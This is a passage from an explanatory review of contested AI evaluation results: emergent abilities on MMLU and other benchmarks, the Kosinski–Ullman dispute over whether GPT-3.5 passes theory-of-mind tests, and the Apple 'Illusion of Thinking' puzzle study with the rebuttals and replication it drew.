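Even so, models may not suddenly gain knowledge at the threshold. To do well on MMLU, a model also has to answer in the required format, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes the jump on MMLU to learning this format. If that work is right, models may know many of the answers before the threshold and learn the format only when they reach it. That would be a real change in the model, but a less alarming one than suddenly gaining knowledge in dozens of subjects. Learning the format wouldn't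 explain the threshold on GSM8K, where answers are open-ended, but Du and colleagues did not rescore that dataset with a continuous metric.

The loss is also less useful for prediction than these results suggest. Its value depends on the training text and on how that text is divided into tokens, so other developers can't simply use 2.2 as a threshold. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but had very different abilities after a change in the kind of data.

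### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

A year after the follow-up, its first author returned to Wei's question of whether smooth quantities can predict the scores people care about. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five model families, with up to 13 billion weights, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced how a predictable quantity turns into an unpredictable score.

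The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. The next step turns this into a probability and divides it by the total probability of the options on offer:

$$p_{\text{choices}}(\text{correct})=\frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

The last step gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability. For every question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly the result of each step correlates with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start, but only 40% did after the division. Converting the result to a Brier score changed the correlations little, while scoring it as right or wrong weakened them again.

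The division matters because it makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. If a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4, it answers correctly when the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over the other three, but incorrectly when one of them gets all of it. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probability of each wrong option too. Those probabilities can vary by many orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct answer, and averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out the fluctuations.

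This partly corrects the 2023 paper, which had presented switching to the Brier score as a way to reveal "smooth, continuous and predictable improvements". According to the later paper, such metrics are not enough to restore predictability. A curve without jumps can still be hard to extrapolate. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong answer option in each question, but they don't know whether these trends would hold for larger models.

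Average performance across many tests may be easier to predict than performance on a single test. A 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues reported clearer trends for dozens of benchmarks combined than for individual tasks. Predicting the average helps a developer decide whether a training run is worth its cost, but it is less helpful to someone worried about one dangerous ability.

### Different outcomes from the same training

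Most of the curves in this debate come from one training run per model size, because large runs are expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy rose gradually, and so did their average score. But the most common outcome jumped once success became more common than failure. Someone who trained a single network at each size could see a sudden breakthrough or a smooth rise, depending on the random seeds.

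Both groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the metric did not create them. There was also a true threshold, since highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. Such a threshold can lie well below the size at which most runs succeed, so the jump in a typical curve doesn't show the minimum size an ability requires.

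Training a full language model dozens of times was too expensive, so the researchers took the smallest version of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, and reset its last layers 80 times. They then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, one group of runs still scored near zero, while another scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all runs scored around 25% or higher. A version three times as large reached that level with only 10% MMLU questions. The runs near zero had failed to learn the answer format, so the experiment shows more about how models learn to take a test than about how they acquire knowledge. Resetting a few layers may also produce a different kind of variation from training a model from scratch.

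If these results extend to large models, both sides of the original dispute were partly right, because an individual run can show a sudden jump in ability while the chance of a jump changes gradually with model size. A useful forecast would then have to include the probability that a run succeeds, and estimating that requires more than one run per size.

Variation between runs may also explain why other studies seem to disagree. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 public models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. But pooling so many different models could smooth over jumps in individual families, just as averaging over many seeds hides jumps in individual runs.

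Gu and colleagues (2025) did find sharp transitions under a continuous metric. They mixed made-up biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, the models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds were visible in the loss. These controlled experiments on one kind of memorisation show that sharp transitions can occur without a harsh metric, but not that most claimed emergent abilities are sharp in this way.

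### Sharpness, predictability and change inside the model

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the performance curve is sharp, whether it is predictable, and whether anything changes abruptly inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues mainly answered the first. They showed that the same GPT-3 outputs on arithmetic can look sudden under one metric and gradual under another. Other abilities have to be checked case by case, since some jumps remain when the metric changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a test that mixes easy and hard questions can also create an apparent threshold, so it recommends checking whether a jump persists across metrics, subsets of questions and prompts.

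Schaeffer and colleagues made less progress on predictability. They fitted a smooth formula to models whose scores were already known, which is easier than forecasting the score of a model that doesn't exist yet. Even where the exact-match score follows $p^L$, with $p$ the per-token accuracy and $L$ the answer length in tokens, a small error in forecasting $p$ becomes a larger error in the score. For a ten-token answer, a developer who expects $p=0.90$ for the next model but gets 0.95 would predict a score of 35% and see 60%. Berti and colleagues list several newer forecasting methods, including ones that use the training loss or easier substitute tasks. For multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer's later work suggests that the problem is still largely unsolved.

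The follow-up examined only outputs, so it did not test whether anything changes abruptly inside a model. A smooth loss can't settle this either, because the loss is an average over a huge number of tokens and could fall smoothly even if a model acquired thousands of separate skills, each suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis of this kind by Michaud and colleagues and call it very interesting. They also accept that some abilities may appear abruptly while others only seem to.

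Berti and colleagues report that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) go further and argue that no curve of test scores can show whether an ability is emergent. Krakauer and colleagues say researchers have to find a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. Berti and colleagues agree and note that such evidence exists for only a handful of the 137 emergent abilities on Wei's list.

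*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures jump at the same time, and interprets this as a real reorganisation of the network. But some of these measures, such as word length and vocabulary, describe the text a model writes, so they are indirect evidence of what happens inside it.

In 2026, researchers still describe the outcome differently. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) treats the apparent jumps as largely a product of nonlinear metrics, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as sudden but adds that this is contested. Differing definitions of "emergent" add to the confusion. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes several in current use, including one that covers any property a model has without explicit training for it. By that definition, a model that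 gradually learned to add from ordinary text would have an emergent ability, and the follow-up's findings don't count against emergence in this sense.

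## Whether GPT-3.5 passed tests of theory of mind

A model may answer a test correctly without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In a preprint of 4 February 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, solved tests of theory of mind about as well as nine-year-old children. Within about two weeks, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman replied that trivial changes to the test stories made the model fail.

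Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to others. Psychologists often test it with *false-belief tasks*, in which a character believes something the person taking the test knows to be untrue. Kosinski used two kinds. In an *unexpected contents* task, a bag full of popcorn has a label that reads "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, but she reads the label, so she should believe it contains chocolate. In an *unexpected transfer* task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. When John comes back, he should look for the cat in the basket.

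### Forty stories about mistaken people

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-1, GPT-2, six models from the GPT-3 family (the newest was GPT-3.5) and Bloom, an open alternative. The models might have seen the classic stories in training, so research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 20 new ones of each kind. Each model had to complete three sentences about a story, one about the facts and two about the character's belief, and then do the same for a reversed version in which, for example, popcorn and chocolate were swapped. A task counted as solved only if all six answers were right. A model guessing between the two options would solve a task once in 64 tries on average.

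Models with up to 6.7 billion weights solved almost none of the tasks. Bloom and the first version of the largest GPT-3 model solved about 30%, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%. GPT-3.5 solved all 20 transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 contents tasks, or about 93% overall. Kosinski matched these scores to published averages for children, which put the January 2022 version at the level of seven-year-olds and GPT-3.5 at that of nine-year-olds. These ages are only rough; in his March 2023 abstract, Kosinski matched the same 70% score to six-year-olds.

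The preprint's abstract concludes that an ability like theory of mind "may have spontaneously emerged as a byproduct of language models' improving language skills". "Spontaneously" means that nobody built it in. The main text goes a little further and suggests, with a call for caution, that recent models possess the ability. Some of the steep rise in scores is due to the scoring rule, which required all six answers to be right. If the answers were independent, scores of 30%, 70% and 93% would correspond to about 82%, 94% and 99% of single answers being right.

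Kosinski also anticipated the objection that GPT-3.5 might have solved the tasks through some unknown pattern in language. He argued that psychologists would then have to re-examine decades of research, since people might be using the same pattern. He shuffled the words of one story of each kind 10,000 times to rule out one simple pattern, word frequency. GPT-3.5 then gave the right set of answers 3% of the time for the contents story and 11% for the transfer story, both below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

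Shuffling can't rule out another shortcut. The character was mistaken in all 40 tasks, so a model could pass by choosing the false option whenever a sentence was about the character's belief. Reversing the story doesn't help, because the character is mistaken in that version too. Kosinski had some evidence that GPT-3.5 wasn't using this shortcut. In an extended version of the cat story, John watched Mark move the cat, and GPT-3.5's probability that John would look in the basket dropped to 10%. In an extended popcorn story, Sam opened the bag and looked inside, and GPT-3.5 switched to predicting, with a probability of about 100%, that she believed it contained popcorn. But these were only two stories, and the scored test included none like them.

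### Ullman's alterations

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took the popcorn story and the cat story and changed each in four ways, so that the character would no longer hold the false belief. Kosinski had made his materials public, and Ullman used the same set-up. These are five of the eight alterations, with GPT-3.5's completion of the sentence about what the character believes:

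| Change to the story | What the character should believe | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam can't read | Unknown | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket (99%) |

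The results are a little less uniform than they appear in the table. For the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "popcorn", a probability of 58% after Kosinski's indirect sentence, "She loves eating". An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported a failure here too, but he corrected this after tracing it to an extra space in his prompt, which had changed the model's answer to "chocolate". An answer that depends on a stray space is still weak evidence that GPT-3.5 has a robust grasp of Sam's beliefs.

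Some of the altered stories are also ambiguous. In one, Mark phones John to tell him that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. But the story still ends with the original line that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away, which a reader could take as a hint that he is mistaken. The story in which Sam writes the label herself doesn't have this problem.

Ullman concluded that theory of mind had "probably not" emerged in such models. He also rejected Kosinski's claim that researchers must either credit the models with theory of mind or doubt the tests. People judge minds by behaviour and by what they know about the process that produced it. For example, they don't feel rude for ignoring a message that wishes them a nice day if they know it is a recording. A test can therefore be valid for children but provide little evidence about a language model, which learns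 from far more text and probably works differently.

### How much a failure should count

Ullman argues that eight failures on two stories outweigh 37 successes out of 40, and compares the case to a machine that gets 100 simple products such as 5 × 5 right but can't work out 213 × 261. The machine would average more than 99%, but its one failure is more informative than that score, because a general method for multiplying would also work on larger numbers and a memorised table wouldn't.

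Ullman's argument is effective against a claim of general ability. It has less force against the claim that a model can track beliefs in some situations, which is compatible with failure in others. It also depends on where the burden of proof lies. Ullman wants researchers to start from a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind, because people are too quick to see minds in things. Someone without that presumption would want to know how often the model fails. Ullman's examples can't show this, because he chose the two stories and mentions trying more variations than he describes.

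A failure is also informative only if a system with theory of mind would have passed. Suppose a system that merely matches patterns fails a variant 95% of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds in favour of pattern matching by $0.95/0.05=19$ if people fail the variant 5% of the time, but by only $0.95/0.5=1.9$ if they fail it half the time.

Ullman assumed that people would find his changes trivial, but he didn't test this. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave similar variants to 757 people and to GPT models. The models did badly, as in earlier studies, but the people also failed on half of the variants. One of these was apparently the transparent container, Ullman's best-known example. The participants may have read carelessly or followed the story's familiar script, and Strachan and colleagues say the reasons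 need more study. Either way, a model's failure on a variant that people also get wrong is weak evidence that it lacks something people have.

The same study shows how a test can mislead in both directions. In its test of *faux pas*, a character unknowingly says something hurtful, such as calling a friend's new curtains horrible. The key question is whether the speaker knew the relevant fact, and the correct answer is always no. LLaMA2-70B, a model from Meta, beat the human participants, but further tests suggested that it was biased towards saying that people don't know things. GPT-4 did worse than people, usually because it answered that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it got every item right. Its low score reflected reluctance to commit itself, not a failure to draw the inference. (Critics raised a similar objection to the puzzle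 tests in the next section.)

### The revised test

Kosinski reworked his test in 2023 after comments from journal reviewers, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study online in October 2024, almost 21 months after the first preprint. In a revised preprint, retitled *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, he writes that critics, including Ullman, helped him improve the methods.

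The main addition was a set of *true-belief controls*, stories changed just enough that the character is no longer mistaken. In the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains. In the cat story, John sees the move, or hears about it, or Mark puts the cat back where it was. A model that always assumes the character is wrong fails these controls. Each task now had eight stories (the false-belief story, three controls and reversed versions of all four) with two prompts each, and the model had to get all 16 answers right. Within each task, Kosinski had in effect adopted Ullman's rule that one failure outweighs many successes.

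| Model | Original tasks | Revised stories | Revised stories with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 95% | not given | 75% |

GPT-3.5 scored below the average for three-year-olds. GPT-4, which OpenAI released after the original exchange, matched six-year-olds, scoring 90% on unexpected contents and 60% on unexpected transfer. Even so, according to the preprint's change log, "the results and the conclusions remain the same". This is fair for the general pattern, since newer models still did better, but not for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original headline. The abstract of the published article, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), more cautiously presents the emergence of an ability like theory of mind as one "intriguing possibility" among several interpretations.

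Kosinski still objected that Ullman's eight stories, based on two of Kosinski's 40 tasks, give no failure rate, and that no number of failures can prove that a model lacks an ability. The first objection is sound. The second overlooks that solving a task doesn't prove the ability either if the model can use a shortcut, and Kosinski's own controls showed that most of GPT-3.5's successes were of doubtful value. He also made the testable suggestion that GPT-3.5 might have failed on transparent containers because it didn't understand transparency, which has little to do with beliefs.

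### What the models missed about the transparent container

Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, did so by adding one missing step at a time to stories with transparent containers and checking which addition helped. They used 14 stories adapted from Kosinski's, sampled each answer 20 times, and had the models choose between the contents and the label, so guessing would score 50%. The results, as percentages of correct answers:

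| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Transparent" container | 22 | 20 |
| "See-through" container | 19 | 20 |
| Transparent container "that anyone can see inside of" | 19 | 20 |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37 | 40 |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54 | 90 |

(The GPT-3.5 here is a chat version from March 2023, not the model that Ullman tested.)

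GPT-4 failed the original version of Ullman's transparent-container task as badly as GPT-3.5 did, even though it had solved 90% of Kosinski's contents tasks. Kosinski's controls included opened bags and helpful cousins but no transparent containers, so GPT-4's score on his tasks doesn't show that it could handle Ullman's alterations in general.

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion. GPT-4 improved most, to about 90%, when the story stated that the character recognised the contents. Part of this gain came from other features of the added sentence, since GPT-4 scored 27% when the character recognised what was written on the label and 56% when she "visualizes" the contents. Both scores are well below 90%, so Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 mainly failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise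 what is in it.

This result supports neither side completely. A model that only matched the stories to familiar examples shouldn't improve so much, because the added sentence doesn't make the stories any more like those examples. But working out what people know from what they can see is arguably part of theory of mind, so the added sentence supplies some of the reasoning being tested. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, interpret the study more favourably to the models. They attribute many of the errors to limited knowledge of the world, since a language model has never seen a transparent bag. That fits poorly with the finding that it didn't help to tell the models that anyone could see inside the bag.

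### From GPT-3.5 to language models in general

Ullman's correction about GPT-3.5 has held up well. The strongest support comes from Kosinski's revision, in which the model's score fell from 90% to 20% on a much larger set of stories than Ullman had used. Ullman's reply couldn't show that language models in general lack theory of mind, and he expected that later ones might pass both the classic tests and his variations. GPT-4 soon passed most of the classic tests, but not the stories with transparent containers.

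Researchers still disagree, partly because they mean different things by "theory of mind". In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish two questions: whether a model attributes the same mental states as people do when it reads about the same actions, and whether it does so by the same kind of computation. Most of the favourable evidence concerns the first question, and most of the unfavourable evidence, including Ullman's own, was meant to address the second, so both sets of findings could be right. They also concede that altered stories may test general reasoning as well as theory of mind, which is a limitation of Ullman's original method.

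Language models often do well on tests of theory of mind. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues tested models on nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another believes. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4 did better than people in that study even on chains of six mental states. In a Chinese review, *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) conclude that models perform much like people on these tasks but through fundamentally different internal processes. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* finds that commercial models are steadily improving, but leaves open whether high scores reflect an ability that generalises.

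Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tried to test the second question more directly. They looked for a coherent and consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour, whether or not it resembled the human one. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. This test is fairer than requiring a model to reason exactly as people do, but GPT-4o is no longer a leading model.

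The scores on transparent containers come from even older models, both released in 2023, so they can't show how the leading models of 2026 would do. A high score on the same stories would now be hard to interpret, because Ullman's alterations have been public since February 2023 and may be in the training data. He had foreseen this and declined to publish a systematic set of variations, arguing that a model could learn to pass it and researchers still wouldn't know what the model had learned.

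## Whether reasoning models fail on puzzles beyond a certain size

In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested *reasoning models*, language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on puzzles that varied only in size. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported that accuracy falls to zero beyond a certain size, and that the models think less as the puzzles approach that size. A comment dated 10 June attributed the failures to the tests. It was right about one puzzle and mostly wrong about another, and its human author explained within a week that he had meant it as a joke.

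### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better. Contamination is a possible reason, since the older questions had more time to get into training data. The researchers used puzzles instead because they could set each puzzle's size and check every move with a simulator.

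| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $N$ disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^N-1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers on a line with one free space | $(N+1)^2-1$ |
| River Crossing | Take $N$ actors and their $N$ agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present | Roughly proportional to $N$ (11 for $N=3$) |
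| Blocks World | Rearrange $N$ stacked blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to $N$ |

The researchers mainly compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on and DeepSeek-R1, with their counterparts that answer directly. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They sampled 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. An attempt counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal.

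On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but the chains became shorter again near the size where accuracy collapsed. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

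Shojaee and colleagues were most surprised that the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes even when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. Carrying out a known procedure should take much less work than discovering one.

The Apple researchers concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers. They also acknowledged that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning. Some commentators made stronger claims. The creator of an AI writing tool, quoted in VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not*, announced that Apple had just proved that such models "don't actually reason at all". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thought the paper cast serious doubt on whether they could ever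 achieve general intelligence on their own. Neither claim follows from the test, because the same models solved the smaller puzzles.

### Tower of Hanoi and the output limit

The comment *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) argued that the models had failed at Tower of Hanoi because a full list of moves was longer than they were allowed to write. Its listed authors were "C. Opus", which was Anthropic's model Claude Opus, and Alex Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy, an American funding organisation.

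This can be checked with a short calculation. The prompt asks for each move as three numbers, one for the disk and two for the pegs. With brackets and commas, that comes to roughly 10 tokens, so the whole list needs about

$$T(N)\approx 10\,(2^N-1)$$

tokens. Opus and Lawsen instead assumed 5 tokens a move but claimed that a model has to repeat the full list at every step, so that the total grows with the square of the number of moves:

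$$T(N)\approx 5\,(2^N-1)^2$$

The two estimates are very different:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, one list at 10 per move | Tokens, formula in the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 20,000 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,000 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 325,000 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 335 million |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the list for 12 disks fits and the list for 13 doesn't, so the comment was right that any failure at 13 disks or more is uninformative. The limit may matter at 12 disks too. Models were instructed to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning, and one full draft plus the final answer would take about 82,000 tokens.

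But the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks. The 255 moves needed for 8 disks use about 4% of the limit, so a model could write out the list more than 20 times. The comment reached the opposite conclusion only because its squared formula assumes that the model must write a new list after every move. The prompt asks only for a complete list for each solution the model considers and one at the end.

Opus and Lawsen also got the wrong answer from their own formula. They put the largest solvable puzzle at 7 to 8 disks for a limit of 64,000 tokens and at 8 disks for o3-mini, which they say had 100,000. Their formula gives

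$$\left\lfloor\log_2\sqrt{64{,}000/5}\right\rfloor=6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left\lfloor\log_2\sqrt{100{,}000/5}\right\rfloor=7$$

The printed values happen to match the sizes at which the models Apple tested failed, which made the argument look much better than it was. The formula also contradicts Apple's data, in which DeepSeek-R1 solved the 8-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts. This would have been impossible if a solution took 325,000 tokens.

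A better argument in the comment is that models sometimes stop early even when they could continue. A Twitter user who repeated the experiment had posted an output in which the model described the pattern and said it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Grading this as a failure treats stopping early as an inability to continue, much like the mistake made when GPT-4 was tested on faux pas as a measure of theory of mind. Stopping early could also explain some of the shortened reasoning, but it can't explain illegal moves, such as putting a large disk on a smaller one. Shojaee and colleagues report that on the 8-disk puzzle, the first wrong move typically came after 40 to 50 moves.

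Opus and Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They report "very high accuracy" but give no figures, and they note in a footnote that they ran too few trials for a proper statistical test. The program is a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen many times. Writing it shows that a model knows the method, but even a perfect score would leave open whether the model can carry out the method by itself for hundreds of steps, which is what Apple tested.

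### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

The other objection was sound. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for two with two or three pairs, and a boat for three with more. Opus and Lawsen pointed out that a boat for three makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs, which is why the models scored zero on those puzzles.

When there are agents on both banks, an actor separated from their own agent would be with someone else's, which the rules forbid, so each bank can hold only complete pairs. A boat for three can then move only one pair at a time. A pair also has to bring the boat back, so each round trip leaves the number of people on each bank unchanged.

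Progress is possible only on the trip that first splits the agents between the banks and the trip that reunites them on the far side. The first can carry at most three agents, and at least one must return with the boat, which leaves two across. The last can carry at most three more. This makes five in total, so a sixth pair can never cross.

Opus and Lawsen also wrote that models had received zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but they didn't cite any output in which a model did this. They established that the larger puzzles couldn't measure ability, which is enough reason to discard those results but not to count them as successes.

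### A joke that became a rebuttal

9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (13 June 2025) described the comment as a "detailed rebuttal", and VentureBeat also treated it as a serious paper. The trade site RCR Wireless attributed it to Anthropic, apparently because the author line lists Anthropic as C. Opus's affiliation. RCR Wireless has since added a correction at the top of its article, *Anthropic fires back*, explaining that the first author is a model and that Lawsen has called the exercise a joke.

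Lawsen wrote in a blog post, quoted on 16 June by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, that he had intended the comment as "obvious satire". Then a researcher in the field told him that reviewers regularly see conference submissions of about that quality, and he realised that he had "messed up". According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he had Claude write the text and described it as full of errors. He called going viral "kind of scary".

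Some of the errors were easy to find. The reference list gives the Apple paper the repository number of DeepSeek's report on R1. The acknowledgements thank people for spotting mismatched parentheses in a formula in an earlier draft, but those readers apparently didn't check what the formula meant. By 25 June, researchers were citing the comment under a plainer title with Lawsen as its only author.

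After learning that Lawsen's comment was a joke, some readers wrongly dismissed its valid points too. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called the comment "error-ridden" and concluded that the Apple paper still looked basically correct. He was right about the errors in the token estimate, but Apple's study did include unsolvable puzzles, whatever Lawsen's motives were. Kellogg more accurately described the comment as a joke paper that identified real problems with Apple's study.

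The follow-up was fast and popular, but partly wrong. Readers could have tested its token estimate by counting the tokens in one list of moves, but the estimate matched the reported collapse, so those who already doubted Apple's conclusion had little reason to check it.

### Apple's reply

Shojaee and colleagues responded to their critics in a revised version of the paper. They removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They explain the second change by saying that from six pairs on, the best boat size is four, which changes the structure of the problem and makes it "less suitable" for testing planning. They should have said plainly that they had asked the models to solve impossible puzzles.

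The rest of their reply on River Crossing is stronger. Performance mostly collapsed once the puzzle had three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings with a two-person boat. That solution is far too short for the token limit to matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake around the fourth crossing, although it solved the 5-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time.

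Opus and Lawsen explained this contrast by arguing that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A simple rule determines each of the many moves in Tower of Hanoi, while the solver has to search for the few moves in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues answered that an 11-move River Crossing puzzle has a much smaller search space than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi. But the size of Tower of Hanoi's search space is irrelevant if the model already knows the rule and doesn't need to search.

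"The Illusion of Thinking" also suggests that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the models had less practice with them. This is plausible, but the paper used puzzles to avoid the influence of training data on mathematics benchmarks. If success depends on how often a puzzle appears in the training data, the puzzles don't avoid that influence either.

Other critics asked why the models weren't allowed to use tools. Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation organisation METR, argued that a model with a simple code interpreter can solve the puzzles in general, and that the shorter reasoning may reflect good judgement about when not to write out thousands of error-prone steps. According to The Decoder, he also thinks tests should consider the whole system, since chatbots such as ChatGPT already come with such tools. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student asking to use software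 in a calculus exam, when the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands.

Allowing tools makes sense when measuring what an AI product can do, and forbidding them makes sense when measuring how reliably a model follows a procedure. Shojaee and colleagues also question whether a model that can't carry out sequential steps reliably could be expected to write complex code. But for Tower of Hanoi at least, models can apparently write a correct program to solve the puzzle even when they can't list the moves themselves.

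### A replication in July

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two disputed puzzles the following month with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials per setting. To remove the output limit from Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. If the models had failed only because the answer was too long, this should have fixed the problem.

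Gemini's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi fell as the number of disks rose from 3 to 10. It failed consistently from about 8 disks on, close to the size at which the models Apple tested collapsed. In a second version, two copies of Gemini took turns proposing moves and shared a memory. The pair began to struggle at only 4 disks. They rarely broke the rules, but often cycled between the same positions without getting closer to the goal.

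The number of tokens per request also rose with puzzle size and then fell once the puzzle became too hard, as in Apple's experiment. This is evidence against the simplest version of Chan's explanation, because a model that has to give only a few moves doesn't save much by cutting its reasoning short. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret the fall as an implicit recognition that the task is too difficult. Token counts alone can't confirm that, because a model that has gone wrong might stop early for other reasons.

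The River Crossing results were the opposite. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles. A puzzle is solvable for any number of pairs if the boat holds at least four people, and for up to $2k-1$ pairs if it holds a smaller number $k$. Gemini had little trouble with a two-person boat, where the models Apple tested had collapsed at three pairs. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

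Solving the puzzle for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat that holds four allows a simple repeating pattern. Two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back. Each round trip gains one pair, so 100 pairs need 98 round trips and a final crossing, or 197 moves. The model has to keep count of the pairs, but it doesn't need to search once it has found the pattern. The five-pair puzzle with a boat for three has no such pattern, since progress depends on getting a few particular crossings exactly right.

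Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the peak in difficulty differently. They suggest that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three are easier because they have more solutions, but by their own rule those puzzles have none. This mistake is a little surprising because the paper criticises others for testing unsolvable puzzles, but it doesn't affect the measured results.

The study is small, and a model that fails all ten trials could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It also tested only one model and read Apple's scores by eye from the published graphs. Even so, it separates the comment's two objections fairly well. The failures on Tower of Hanoi persisted without the output limit, but the River Crossing results changed completely once the impossible puzzles were removed.

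### Collapse or accumulated errors

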